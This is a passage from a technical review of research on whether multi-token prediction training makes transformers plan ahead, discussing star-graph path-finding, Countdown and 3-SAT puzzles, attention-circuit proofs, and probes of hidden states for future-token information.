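In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested shorter paths. They trained each model only on the first step and on paths of a single length, so it had no easier cases to learn from. A small transformer solved graphs with up to five paths when the goal was three edges from the start. At four edges, the shortest length Bachmann and Nagarajan used, its accuracy dropped to chance. Increasing its depth from 8 to 32 layers made no difference.

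Much larger models did only slightly better. After further training on the task, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B reached five edges, though GPT-4o's limit is uncertain because its further training used only 100 examples. GPT-5.4, which outsiders can't train further, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

Learning the method seems to be harder than carrying it out. Models that learned to solve five-edge paths could also solve some paths of up to eight edges, although training directly on six-edge paths failed. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers searched at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of short and long searches. This agrees with Frydenlund's finding that the original task lacks easier cases.

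NTP can even succeed on the first step alone if the model knows the graph in advance. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorise the edges of a single star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. After also learning the first step towards some of the goals, the models predicted the first step towards goals whose complete paths they had never seen, with up to 100% accuracy.

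The vectors for the first and last nodes of a path had become more similar to each other than to the vectors for nodes on other paths. The model could therefore match a goal to its first step in a single comparison instead of chaining lookups. So the original failure depends on the model having to work out an unfamiliar graph from its prompt.

### From star graphs to ordinary text

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. Suppose a friend betrays the hero and later turns out to have been a double agent. The author has to decide that the friend is a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model trained with teacher forcing can predict the double-agent twist from the betrayal it has already read, so it may never learn that the twist shaped the earlier scene. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text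 generation.

Their only other experiment was on three-digit addition, where carrying makes the first digits of the answer depend on later ones. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training on this task. This suggests that revealing earlier digits can slow learning, but ordinary training failed completely only on star graphs.

Ordinary text differs from star graphs in ways that probably make planning easier to learn. Its words have meanings, related words tend to be near each other, and predicting it requires looking ahead over many distances, from one word when choosing *an* before *accountant* to perhaps eight tokens when preparing a rhyme. The short cases could help a model learn the longer ones, much as short paths do in graph search. Frydenlund expects the failure to be weaker or absent in more complex tasks, but hasn't tested this on text.

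Success on star graphs is also limited evidence of planning in text. The prompt states the goal and only one answer is correct, whereas a model writing a couplet has to choose its own ending from many possible ones. Frydenlund argues that the task is unsuitable for judging new planning methods because the results depend so heavily on details such as the order of the edges.

The results on search depth matter for models that write out their reasoning. When Xu and colleagues let models write each backward step, the models solved paths of 20 edges after only 20 training updates. If similar limits apply elsewhere, models will have to write out long plans, which people can monitor.

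### How teacherless training differs from multi-token prediction

*The Belief State Transformer* describes teacherless training as a form of multi-token prediction (MTP), because the model predicts several future tokens without receiving the tokens in between. But teacherless training differs from the MTP designs that Meta and DeepSeek use for large language models.

Teacherless training covers the whole answer, however long, while Meta's main design predicts four tokens from each position. Each placeholder also passes through all the network's layers, so the model can use much more computation to predict distant tokens than Meta's one-layer heads provide. A teacherless model generates each answer token without using the earlier ones it picked as input. This works on a star graph, where only one answer is right, but on ordinary text it could combine words from different continuations, as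 in *an nurse*.

Meta's and DeepSeek's designs both keep the ordinary next-token loss with teacher forcing, so the main prediction can still use the shortcut. Their extra predictions differ. After the start node 4, Meta's second head has to predict 2 without receiving 8. It can do so by looking one step back from the goal, the kind of easier problem that helped in Frydenlund's experiments. DeepSeek's module receives the true 8 and can look up the edge *8 2*, so the shortcut works for its extra prediction too.

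## Does multi-token training make small models plan, and by what mechanism?

Meta's multi-token prediction (MTP) design has an extra head that can't use the star-graph shortcut. Huang and colleagues tested whether the design teaches small transformers to find the right first step, then tried to prove why it works.

Their models have parallel heads, each a single linear layer on a shared trunk. After training they used only the next-token head.

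### Graphs, trees and puzzles

On star graphs with two paths of five nodes, next-token prediction (NTP) stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, for every amount of training data. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples.

Huang and colleagues then removed the shortcut by using binary trees, where every node before the end of a path has two outgoing edges, so the node just written no longer determines the next one. NTP now improved with more data and larger models, but MTP stayed ahead in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. They conclude that MTP does more than block the shortcut.

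The tree result also fits Frydenlund's explanation that models need easier cases to learn from. A tree offers a choice at every step, and the choices near the goal take only one or two backward lookups. Huang and colleagues note that the comparison is limited because a fixed tree shape allows only a limited number of different problems, and a large model with enough data may memorise them all.

They also tested two kinds of puzzle. In Countdown, the model has to reach a target by combining given numbers. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In 3-SAT, it has to set variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$", is true. Each 3-SAT problem had 7 variables and 45 clauses. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

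| Tokens predicted per position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 4 | 62.09 | 63.10 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 6 | 63.17 | 82.00 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The 3-SAT gain is very large, perhaps because the task resembles a star graph. If the 45 clauses are random, a given assignment satisfies them all with probability $(7/8)^{45}$, or about 0.25%, and there are only 128 assignments, so a solvable problem usually has one or a few solutions. The value of the first variable then depends on all the others. Teacher forcing helps with the later variables but not with the first. If each variable takes one token, seven-token prediction covers the whole assignment from the start of the answer. Having few solutions also reduces the risk that parallel heads mix values from different solutions.

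On Countdown, seven-token prediction raised accuracy by less than five percentage points, and two-token prediction raised it by almost nothing. These gains are based on the best accuracy each model reached during training, not its final accuracy. Huang and colleagues say that both puzzles require a model to compute the full solution before it writes the first token. Their experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show that the models did this.

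### A circuit that works backwards

To study the mechanism, Huang and colleagues used a much smaller problem, a star graph with two paths of three nodes. In one of their examples, the paths are 3 → 7 → 2 and 3 → 6 → 0, and the goal is 0. The prompt lists the four edges, then the goal, then the start node:

```
3 7 | 6 0 | 7 2 | 3 6 | 0 | 3
```

This makes ten tokens, not counting the separators. The model has to continue with 6 and then 0. Only the 6 is difficult, because 3 also has an edge to 7.

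They trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer. Under MTP, it learned to find the 6 by working backwards from the goal:

1. In layer 1, a position attends to the position just before it. The last position, 10, therefore retrieves the goal, 0, from position 9. Position 4, where 0 appears at the end of an edge, retrieves 6 from position 3.
2. In layer 2, position 10 uses the retrieved 0 to search for the same node in the list of edges. It finds position 4 and copies what layer 1 stored there, which is 6.

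Huang and colleagues call this reverse reasoning. The goal also appears at position 9, and the network learns a penalty that stops layer 2 from choosing that position. The penalty makes no difference in this example because the last edge in the list also ends in 6.

The model they analyse has a simple mathematical form. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for the token at each position, and let $S^{(1)}$ and $S^{(2)}$ contain the attention weights of the two layers. Row 10 of each matrix contains the weights that the last position gives to all ten positions. The next-token head $f_1$ and the extra head $f_2$ compute

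$$f_1=S^{(2)}_{10}\,S^{(1)}Z,\qquad f_2=S^{(1)}_{10}\,Z.$$

The next-token head depends on both layers, because layer 1 determines what is stored at each position and layer 2 selects the position. The extra head takes layer 1's output directly as input.

### Why the two objectives train layer 1 differently

A model trained with NTP has the same two layers and could represent the same circuit. What differs is whether training finds it.

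At position 10, the extra head's target is 0. The head's prediction depends only on layer 1, so the gradient from its error updates layer 1 without passing through layer 2, which has learned nothing yet. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

Before training, position 10 gives all ten positions the same attention weight, 0.1. The goal is always at position 9, and it also appears once in the list of edges, at a place that changes from graph to graph. Attending to the previous position therefore always helps the extra head, while attending to any particular place in the list helps only sometimes. Let $s_p$ be the weight on the previous position and $s_c$ the weight on each of the eight positions in the list. Each weight comes from an underlying score, $w_p$ or $w_c$, which training changes at the rates

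$$\dot w_p=\frac{s_p}{s_p+s_c}-s_p,\qquad \dot w_c=\frac18\cdot\frac{s_c}{s_p+s_c}-s_c.$$

At the start, these rates are 0.4 and about −0.04. The gap grows until layer 1 attends only to the previous position. The factor 1/8 treats the goal as equally likely to be anywhere in the list, although it can only be at one of the four positions that end an edge. Using the more accurate chance of 1/4 for those positions still leaves the previous position well ahead.

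Once layer 1 works, layer 2 only has to find the place in the list that contains the goal node, and the ordinary next-token loss can train it to do this.

Under NTP, errors reach layer 1 only through layer 2, which at first averages over all ten positions. The target is now 6, which appears in the edge list but never at position 9, because that position holds the goal. Attention from position 10 to position 9 therefore adds nothing to the probability of 6. Huang and colleagues calculate that the gradient lowers the score of the previous position and raises the scores of positions further back, which moves layer 1 away from the required circuit.

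### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that layer 1 is trained first, on the extra head's loss alone, and then frozen while layer 2 is trained on the loss for the middle node. It also assumes that layer 1 can use only the distance between positions, not which nodes they contain. Real training updates both layers at once, on all the losses together.

The calculation for NTP leaves out the loss on predicting 0 after 6, which ordinary training includes. For that prediction, the proof's setup has 6 in place of 3 at position 10 and the goal still at position 9, so this part of the loss rewards attention to the previous position. The calculation therefore describes training on the first step alone better than it describes complete NTP. Training on the first step alone also failed for Bachmann and Nagarajan.

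The circuit can't finish the path either. After the model writes 6, position 10 still retrieves the goal, finds position 4 and copies 6, so the model writes 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues prove this in their appendix. The loss on that token is large, but its gradient is close to zero because the attention weights are already near 0 or 1 and hardly respond to training. The larger models that wrote whole paths correctly must have learned more than this circuit.

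In the proof, the token two steps ahead is also unusually easy to predict. It is the goal, which appears in the prompt immediately before the start node, so the second head only has to copy the previous token. On longer paths, the second head's task is harder. The table shows its targets on a path S → A → B → C → G, where G is the goal.

| Path so far ends in | Next token | Easiest way to find it | Token after that | Lookups back from G |
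|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | Three lookups back from G | B | 2 |
| A | B | Follow the edge from A | C | 1 |
| B | C | Follow the edge from B | G | 0 (copy it) |

Under NTP, the only prediction that requires working backwards is the hardest one, A. The second head adds targets that require zero, one and two lookups. A model can learn to copy the goal, then to look back once, then twice, which is most of what it needs to find A. This progression probably explains the success on five-node paths better than the proof does, although no one has proved it.

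Real models also place the extra heads differently. In Meta's design, all heads sit on top of the trunk, so their errors pass back through every trunk layer, just as the next-token error does. Each layer of an ordinary transformer adds its output to a running total, so a head at the top can use some of what layer 1 computed. But the next-token head can do this too, so the proof's clean separation no longer holds.

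The training signal in these tasks is unusually clean because the prompt determines every token of the answer. In ordinary text, the choice of words is partly random. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* points out that this randomness adds noise to the extra gradient, and that larger models and longer training don't remove it. A mechanism that works on star graphs could therefore be weaker on text.

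### Larger models and sequential modules

Huang and colleagues checked the mechanism in a standard transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, trained on a million star graphs, each with five paths of five nodes. With three-token prediction, the model solved all the training and test graphs. When choosing the first step, it attended mainly to the goal, mostly in layers 3 and 4. The model trained with next-token prediction attended mainly to the start node, in layers 7 and 8. It solved 97% of its training graphs but only 20% of new ones, so it had memorised the answers.

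This supports the first half of the mechanism, in which the model retrieves the goal. But any method that solves the task has to use the goal, even one that searches forwards along every path. The attention weights, averaged over eight heads and 544 examples, don't show whether the model then traced the path back node by node. Huang and colleagues also didn't alter any hidden states to see whether the model would choose a different step.

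The proof doesn't cover DeepSeek's sequential modules, but *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) tested them by training eight-layer transformers on 300,000 star graphs for each graph size. The table shows the percentage of new graphs the models solved.

| Graph | NTP | Parallel heads, 2 tokens | Parallel heads, 4 tokens | Sequential modules, 2 tokens | Sequential modules, 4 tokens |
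|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 paths of 3 nodes | 33.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 paths of 3 nodes | 19.5 | 19.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 paths of 5 nodes | 32.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

The sequential modules solved every graph with three-node paths, but did no better than guessing on five-node paths, even with four predicted tokens. We would expect this if the true intermediate nodes let the modules follow edges forwards. On three-node paths, the extra target is the goal, as in the proof, and the trunk can learn to retrieve it from the prompt.

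The results for parallel heads are less consistent. Two-token prediction failed here on graphs with five paths of three nodes, which differ from the graphs in the proof only in the number of paths. Four-token prediction failed on graphs with five paths of five nodes, which Huang and colleagues' model solved completely with three-token prediction. Ahn and colleagues found that Meta's heads also failed on graphs of that size, even though their models received new graphs in every batch. The studies differ in their heads, learning rates and amounts of data, and none of them shows which difference matters.

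Multi-token training has also worked on a pretrained model. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) gave GPT-2 Large extra input tokens, called registers, and trained it to predict later tokens from them. The model then solved star graphs of several sizes on which teacher forcing had failed.

### Learning which nodes lead where

In these star graph experiments, each prompt contains a new graph. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025), each model instead memorised a single graph of 100 nodes and one-way edges during training. In the test, the model received only a start and a goal and had to write a valid path between them.

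The difficult routes combine facts that the model has only learned separately. For example, the training data may contain a path from A to B and a path from B to C, but none from A to C. Earlier work found that models trained with next-token prediction (NTP) often fail to make this connection.

Zhong and colleagues analyse a simplified model with one layer. If $i$ is the current node and $g$ the goal, the model scores each possible next node $k$ by adding two learned numbers:

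$$\text{score}(k)=M_{ik}+V_{gk}.$$

$M_{ik}$ should be high if there is an edge from $i$ to $k$, and $V_{gk}$ if there is some route from $k$ to $g$. The best next node is one that the model can reach in one step and that leads to the goal. To predict the node after that, $k'$, a "transfer layer" $W$ converts the scores:

$$\text{score}_2(k')=\sum_k\,(M_{ik}+V_{gk})\,W_{kk'}.$$

The transfer layer $W$ has to map each node to the nodes that can follow it, so it learns the edges of the graph. When the model predicts more tokens, additional transfer layers learn which nodes are two or more steps apart.

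The extra loss also changes $V$, which is part of the trunk. Suppose the training data contain the path A → B → C → D with D as the goal, and an edge X → C, but no path from X to D. At A, the extra target is C. If the model gives C too low a probability, training raises the score of every node that $W$ records as leading to C. This includes X, so $V$ now correctly records that X leads to D, even though no training path showed it.

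The same update has a cost, because it also raises $M$ for a step from A to X, and this edge may not exist. Zhong and colleagues measured both effects in a simplified model in which $W$ contained the true edges:

| Type of connection | Average learned value |
|---|---|
| Routes that the training data show | 0.63 |
| Routes that the extra loss can infer | 0.34 |
| Edges that exist | 1.90 |
| False edges that the extra loss can introduce | 0.16 |

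Unrelated pairs of nodes had values close to zero. The model therefore learned many true routes from the extra loss, and the false edges stayed weak compared with the real ones.

They then trained ordinary one-layer transformers on up to 200 random graphs. The next table gives the percentage of correct paths, with test routes grouped by how many steps the model has to take before it reaches a node that appeared in the training data on the way to the goal.

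| Training | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Meta's design, 2 tokens | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek's design, 2 tokens | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues' best 2-token version | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |

Meta's design was more accurate than NTP on the harder routes and slightly less accurate on the easier ones. Most test routes were easy, so its overall accuracy was a little lower. With three tokens, it also did worse than NTP on the two-step routes.

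DeepSeek's design did better here than on star graphs, probably because the true next node helps in this task. The transfer layer has to learn which node follows which, and it learns this more easily from the true next node than from the model's uncertain guess. Zhong and colleagues' version also adds the embedding of the true next node to the hidden state, which they call next-token injection. This raised the average value of true edges in the transfer layer from 0.82 to 4.01. They also replaced the transfer matrix with a small transformer of up to six layers.

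### How much of the Blocksworld gain comes from multi-token prediction?

Zhong and colleagues also tested their models on Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks. With four blocks, there are 73 arrangements, and each legal move is an edge between two of them. The training data contained every legal move and between 100 and 500 paths of each length from two to six. The table shows the percentage of correct paths for the smallest and largest training sets.

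| Training | 100 paths per length | 500 paths per length |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 45.62 | 77.94 |
| Meta's design, 2 tokens | 42.42 | 76.27 |
| DeepSeek's design, 2 tokens | 51.32 | 80.23 |
| Next-token injection only | 44.91 | 80.03 |
| Injection and a six-layer transfer layer | 52.84 | 85.70 |

With the largest training set, the best version beat NTP by 7.8 percentage points. DeepSeek's design accounted for 2.3 points of that gain, and the components that Zhong and colleagues added, mainly the six-layer transfer layer, accounted for the other 5.5. Meta's design did slightly worse than NTP. With the smallest training set, DeepSeek's design already achieved most of the gain. Small differences between versions are not reliable, because the ranking changes with the training set size. For example, a one-layer transfer layer did better than the six-layer one with 300 and 400 paths per length.

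The gains from multi-token training also depend on how much a model can store. On graphs with 300 nodes, two-token prediction solved 50.1% of the two-step routes, compared with 56.2% for next-token prediction. When Zhong and colleagues increased the length of the hidden states from 120 to 320 numbers, two-token prediction solved more routes than next-token prediction, 57.5% compared with 55.9%.

At each step, the simplified model chooses a neighbouring node that, according to its stored values, leads to the goal. It doesn't work out a route before taking the first step, even though the task is called planning. MTP made the stored values more complete, which gives the model more complete information about the graph and makes it better at finding routes. This improvement isn't evidence that the model represents the later nodes of its path when it chooses the next one.

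### Repeated names and polynomials

Gloeckle and colleagues ran small experiments on two other abilities. The first was induction, which means completing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. They trained models with 1 million to 1 billion parameters on children's stories. In 100 test stories, they replaced the characters' names with random two-token names. When a name reappeared, a model given its first token could find the second by looking back at an earlier mention.

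Models with up to 30 million parameters were much better at this when they were trained to predict two tokens. Some of the smallest models hardly learned it at all with next-token prediction. Two-token training had no advantage for models with 100 million parameters or more.

Better training data had a similar effect. When Gloeckle and colleagues trained on a mixture of nine parts books to one part children's stories, models learned induction much earlier, and two-token prediction kept its advantage only in the two smallest. They conclude that MTP helps a model learn to move information between positions. Once a model can do this, predicting the second half of a repeated name is an ordinary next-token problem, and they found that the extra loss then slightly hurt performance on this test.

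Induction uses earlier text to predict the next token, so it isn't planning. The result is still relevant because multi-token prediction helped a small model learn a mechanism that larger models, or models trained on better data, learn from next-token prediction anyway.

The other task was polynomial arithmetic. The models had to negate, add, multiply or compose polynomials, where composing means substituting one polynomial into another. Each polynomial had five coefficients from 0 to 6. Arithmetic was modulo 7, and terms with powers of $X$ above the fourth were dropped. Training problems had one to five operations, and some test problems had more.

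Multi-token prediction improved accuracy at every level of difficulty. It helped more than enlarging the model from 30 million to 100 million parameters. It also helped on problems with more operations than any in the training data, though accuracy there remained low. Gloeckle and colleagues trained each configuration only twice, but the pattern was consistent.

These results don't require planning either. The expression determines every coefficient of the answer, so a model doesn't have to choose the first coefficient to suit a later one. The models may have learned from MTP to do the calculation better or to start it earlier, and the accuracy scores don't show which.

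### Planning or a useful circuit?

Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that a model can solve a star graph in two ways. It can plan, by searching along the paths and backtracking, or it can follow the only path back from the goal, which is much simpler. In their view, the reverse reasoning that Huang and colleagues describe lets a model solve the graph without planning.

Following the path back from the goal can still count as internal planning. On a five-node path, a model that finds A by first finding C and B works out the later steps before writing the first. The proof covers the three-node path, which needs the least planning because the model only looks up which node comes before the goal given in the prompt.

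This kind of circuit also depends on every node except the start having exactly one incoming edge, so that working backward never involves a choice. In Countdown, many calculations could come before the final one, and this method would not show which of them is possible with the given numbers. The small gain on Countdown fits the idea that MTP mostly helps models find simple backward procedures. The large gain on 3-SAT is harder to explain this way, because its variables don't form a single chain. No one has examined how the trained models solve 3-SAT.

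Most of the evidence suggests that MTP helps a model learn useful circuits sooner, or with less data, rather than giving it an ability that NTP can't produce. Larger models learned induction without the extra loss, and NTP began to solve binary trees as data and model size increased. Frydenlund also got ordinary language models to solve small star graphs by changing the training examples while keeping the next-token loss. But when data and model size are fixed, learning a circuit sooner may determine whether the model learns it at all, as it did on the original star graphs.

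A transfer test could separate the two explanations. Researchers could train one model with MTP and another with NTP until both solve the same binary trees equally well, then train both with NTP on a different planning task. If MTP taught the first model to look ahead in general, that model should learn the new task faster. If MTP only helped it find a circuit for trees, the advantage should disappear whenever the new task needs a different circuit.

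## Do hidden states hold more about the future after multi-token training?

Hidden states are more direct evidence than accuracy of whether multi-token prediction (MTP) taught a model to look ahead, because accuracy can also improve if MTP only helped the model find a useful circuit. If MTP trains a model to prepare for later tokens, its hidden states should contain more information about those tokens than the states of a matching model trained with next-token prediction (NTP). In most comparisons they do, but the difference is often small and tends to come with slightly worse next-token prediction.

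### Probes on ordinary text

In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion parameters on educational web text. They trained some with next-token prediction, some with Meta's parallel heads or a simpler version with linear heads, and some with DeepSeek's sequential modules. They then froze the models and trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead.

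Tokens two or more places ahead were generally easier to predict from the MTP models' states. The advantage did not hold at every distance, because the version with linear heads fell below NTP from 12 tokens onwards. The MTP models were also worse at predicting the next token:

| Training | Perplexity per byte on new web text (lower is better) | Average score on 22 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| NTP | 1.683 | 40.43 |
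| Meta's design, linear heads | 1.698 | 39.89 |
| Meta's design | 1.712 | 39.31 |
| DeepSeek's design | 1.762 | 35.81 |

The MTP models had seen 12–21% more text than the NTP models, so too little training can't explain these losses. The DeepSeek-style result is the least certain, because it varied a lot between training runs and DeepSeek-V3 itself is a far larger model.

Czinczoll and colleagues measure the trade-off with an "anticipation cost", the increase in next-token loss divided by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. It was about 100 times as high for DeepSeek's design as for the best version of their own method, which trains a model to predict its own later hidden states instead of tokens. They also tried a penalty that pushes the hidden states at different positions apart. This helped the probes predict later tokens even better, but made the model worse at ordinary language modelling.

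The choice of layer limits what these probes can show about planning. In a standard transformer, the last layer's state at one position goes only to the output head, while later positions attend to the layers below it. After developers remove the extra heads, information in that state about a token three places ahead can affect the text only by changing the choice of the next token. Meta's original design is an exception, because its next-token head is another transformer layer and can attend to these states. MTP is also most likely to add information about later tokens to the last layer, since the extra heads take its states as input during training.

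The researchers also looked for planning in the models' behaviour on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. NTP models solved 46.4% of the problems with new targets. Models with Meta's design solved 51.4% when they predicted four tokens per position and 58.1% when they predicted eight. After each equation a model wrote, the researchers checked whether the remaining numbers could still produce the target. Models trained with Meta's or DeepSeek's design kept the target reachable more often than NTP models at every step, and the researchers conclude that these models plan ahead.

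This check shows that MTP models make fewer early moves that put the target out of reach, but not how they avoid them. In the earlier example with 11, 14, 40, 97 and the target 19, a model might begin with 97 − 40 = 57 because 57 is a multiple of 19, without having worked out that 14 − 11 gives the 3 it has to divide by. The check is also not fully independent of the accuracy scores, because a model that solves more problems must keep the target within reach more often.

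### How much a prompt reveals about each later step

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured information in the layers that later positions can read. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small, which has 12 layers, using either NTP or Meta's MTP design. Their method has three steps:

1. The model reads a prompt and continues it. The researchers record the hidden states at every prompt position in all layers except the last, as well as the last-layer state at each later step. They call the last-layer state the decision state, because it determines the probabilities of the next token.
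2. One neural network replaces all the prompt's hidden states with a single code out of 256. Another replaces each decision state with one of 64 codes. Both networks learn to rebuild the original states from the code, so the codes preserve broad differences and lose detail.
3. The researchers count how often each prompt code $a$ occurs together with each decision code $b$, and calculate the mutual information

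$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The method depends on compressing the hidden states. A prompt's full hidden states contain the prompt itself, and if a model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines everything that follows. The full states would then share the maximum possible information with every later decision state, even if the model had prepared nothing. The researchers measure how much of this information remains after compression to 256 codes.

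Compressing the hidden states into codes discards a lot of information. On one of the path-finding tasks, a single code replaces about 591,000 numbers, and the error in the rebuilt states is 75% as large as the states themselves. The researchers tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information, and the codes ranked the cases in the right order. This supports using the measure to compare steps within an experiment, as the researchers do. They don't treat its values as absolute amounts.

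They also divide each result by the largest value across the later steps. Suppose an NTP model's prompt code shares 2, 1 and 0.4 bits with three successive decision states, and an MTP model's shares 4, 2 and 0.8 bits. Both models then get the values 1, 0.5 and 0.2, although the MTP model's code shares twice as much information at each step. The measure can show that information about later steps fades more slowly after MTP, but not that the prompt code contains more of it.

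The decision states of the two models also differ, because the MTP model predicts several tokens from the same state.

### Grammar and path-finding

The first task used sentences of 16 to 67 tokens from an artificial grammar. The prompt code shared the most information with the first decision state, and ten tokens later the shared information had dropped to about a fifth. With MTP, which predicted four tokens per position here, it fell slightly more slowly over that span. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that MTP did not substantially lengthen the model's horizon. The task may have made a much longer horizon hard to achieve, because the grammar randomly selects among several continuations, so no model could predict distant tokens well.

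In the path-finding tasks, the model received a shuffled list of connections and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. Each graph had two correct paths, with two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long one. MTP predicted two tokens per position.

On short paths, the prompt codes of both models were more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal, but a simpler explanation might be that the second node appears right next to the goal in the list of connections. On long paths, the prompt codes of both models were informative about all four intermediate nodes, slightly more evenly after MTP.

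Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then asked whether a model that writes one correct path also represents the other correct path. They calculated how much information the prompt code shared with the unused correct path and divided this by the information it shared with a decoy path that leaves the start but never reaches the goal. A ratio above 1 means the prompt code carries more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

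| Measure | NTP | MTP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short paths | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.05 |
| Ratio, short paths | 7.60 ± 0.78 | 6.29 ± 0.17 |
| Accuracy, long paths | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 0.85 ± 0.02 |
| Ratio, long paths | 1.45 ± 0.01 | 1.82 ± 0.27 |

MTP was clearly ahead only in its accuracy on long paths. On short paths, NTP had the higher average on both measures.

The researchers don't give a score for guessing, but their description of the graphs implies a rough baseline. In the long graphs, two correct paths and one decoy leave the start, so a model that picked one of the three at random and followed it to the end would score about 0.67. The short graphs have two decoys, so the same strategy would score 0.5. Side branches in the graphs could lower these scores.

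By this estimate, the NTP model did no better than guessing on long paths. It may have learned to follow a path without learning which one to choose, as in the star-graph experiments. If so, the long-path comparison is between a model that had largely learned the task and one that had not. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the more even spread of information explains MTP's higher accuracy. But the more even spread could also result from learning to choose the right path, because any training that taught a model to do so would probably make its later steps easier to predict from the prompt.

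The model doesn't need to search for paths to produce these ratios either. Only correct paths contain a node next to the goal, so a prompt code that recorded only the goal's neighbours would share more information with the unused correct path than with the decoy. The ratios for short and long paths also aren't comparable, because the researchers used one code for a whole short path but averaged the results for single nodes on long paths.

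They write in their introduction that MTP "modestly reduces purely myopic behavior" and in their conclusion that they found no consistent differences between the two kinds of model. Both statements fit the data, since MTP had a small advantage on the grammar and on long paths but not on short ones. The conclusion is the safer summary because the clearest difference comes from a task that the NTP model may not have learned.

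### When different paths share a future

MTP also changes which hidden states resemble each other. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, researchers trained six-layer transformers to write routes through graphs of 100 nodes. They then looked for pairs of hidden states with different next tokens but the same token two, three or four places ahead. This table shows how much more similar these pairs were than random pairs on a random graph, measured by cosine similarity:

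| Tokens predicted per position | Same token 2 ahead | Same token 3 ahead | Same token 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (NTP) | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

The next-token prediction model hardly grouped hidden states by their later tokens. The multi-token prediction models did, but mainly at the distances they were trained on. With two-token prediction, for example, the measure of this grouping dropped from 0.210 at two tokens ahead to 0.074 at three, so training on one distance helped only a little at longer ones.

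This grouping can also lead a model to learn steps that the environment doesn't allow. In a small linear model, the researchers reproduced the process that led to weak false edges in Zhong and colleagues' experiments. An error on a later token strengthens the steps towards every node that leads to that token, even where no edge exists.

To measure the effect in transformers, they collected 10,000 cases in which a legal move and an illegal shortcut lead towards the same later token. On the random graph, the average probability of the shortcut rose from 0.0027% with next-token prediction to 0.0104% with four-token prediction. The total probability of all legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5% on that graph, and from 99.8% to 98.9% on a graph that resembles a street network. These changes are small, but a single illegal move makes a whole route invalid.

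The shortcuts in the test account for less than 1% of the lost probability on the random graph. The researchers attribute the overall decline to the same effect across all other illegal moves, but they didn't measure those moves separately. Another possible cause is the small size of the hidden states. Each had only 120 numbers, so information about later tokens may have left less room for information about the next token.

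They repeated the comparison with larger models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan:

| Measure | NTP | 4 tokens | 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Valid routes with random detours | 69.2% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Probe accuracy for the current location | 92.6% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Similarity of states with the same location and goal | 0.693 | 0.722 | 0.820 |
| Distinction precision | 0.357 | 0.298 | 0.293 |

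Distinction precision is the share of the differences a model draws between routes that the real street map supports, where a difference is a continuation that is plausible under the model after one route but not after another. MTP made states that belonged together more similar, but it also made the model worse at distinguishing different situations. The routes themselves were no worse, so this did little practical harm on this task.

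To plan, a model needs to represent both where it is going and which steps it can take now. The graph experiments suggest that MTP can improve the first representation while making the second somewhat worse.

### The same effect without multi-token heads

Other kinds of training can also make later tokens easier to read from hidden states. The method in *SEED* is the closest to MTP. *SEED* fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer model, on school maths problems using two losses. One was the ordinary next-token loss. The other trained the last two layers to predict a block of tokens from deep hidden states for the text before the block and input embeddings for the true tokens within it.

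Like DeepSeek's design, this method gives the model the true intermediate tokens. But it reuses the model's own last layers instead of adding a module, and the researchers applied it only in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining.

The probe experiment used blocks of four tokens and hidden states from layer 26 at 20,000 positions. Linear probes predicted tokens up to five places ahead better from these states than from those of a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The result was the same on programming tasks and science questions. Unlike last-layer states, the states at layer 26 remain available to later positions, because the two layers above attend to them. But the extra loss trains this layer to carry information about future tokens, so the result mainly confirms that the training worked.

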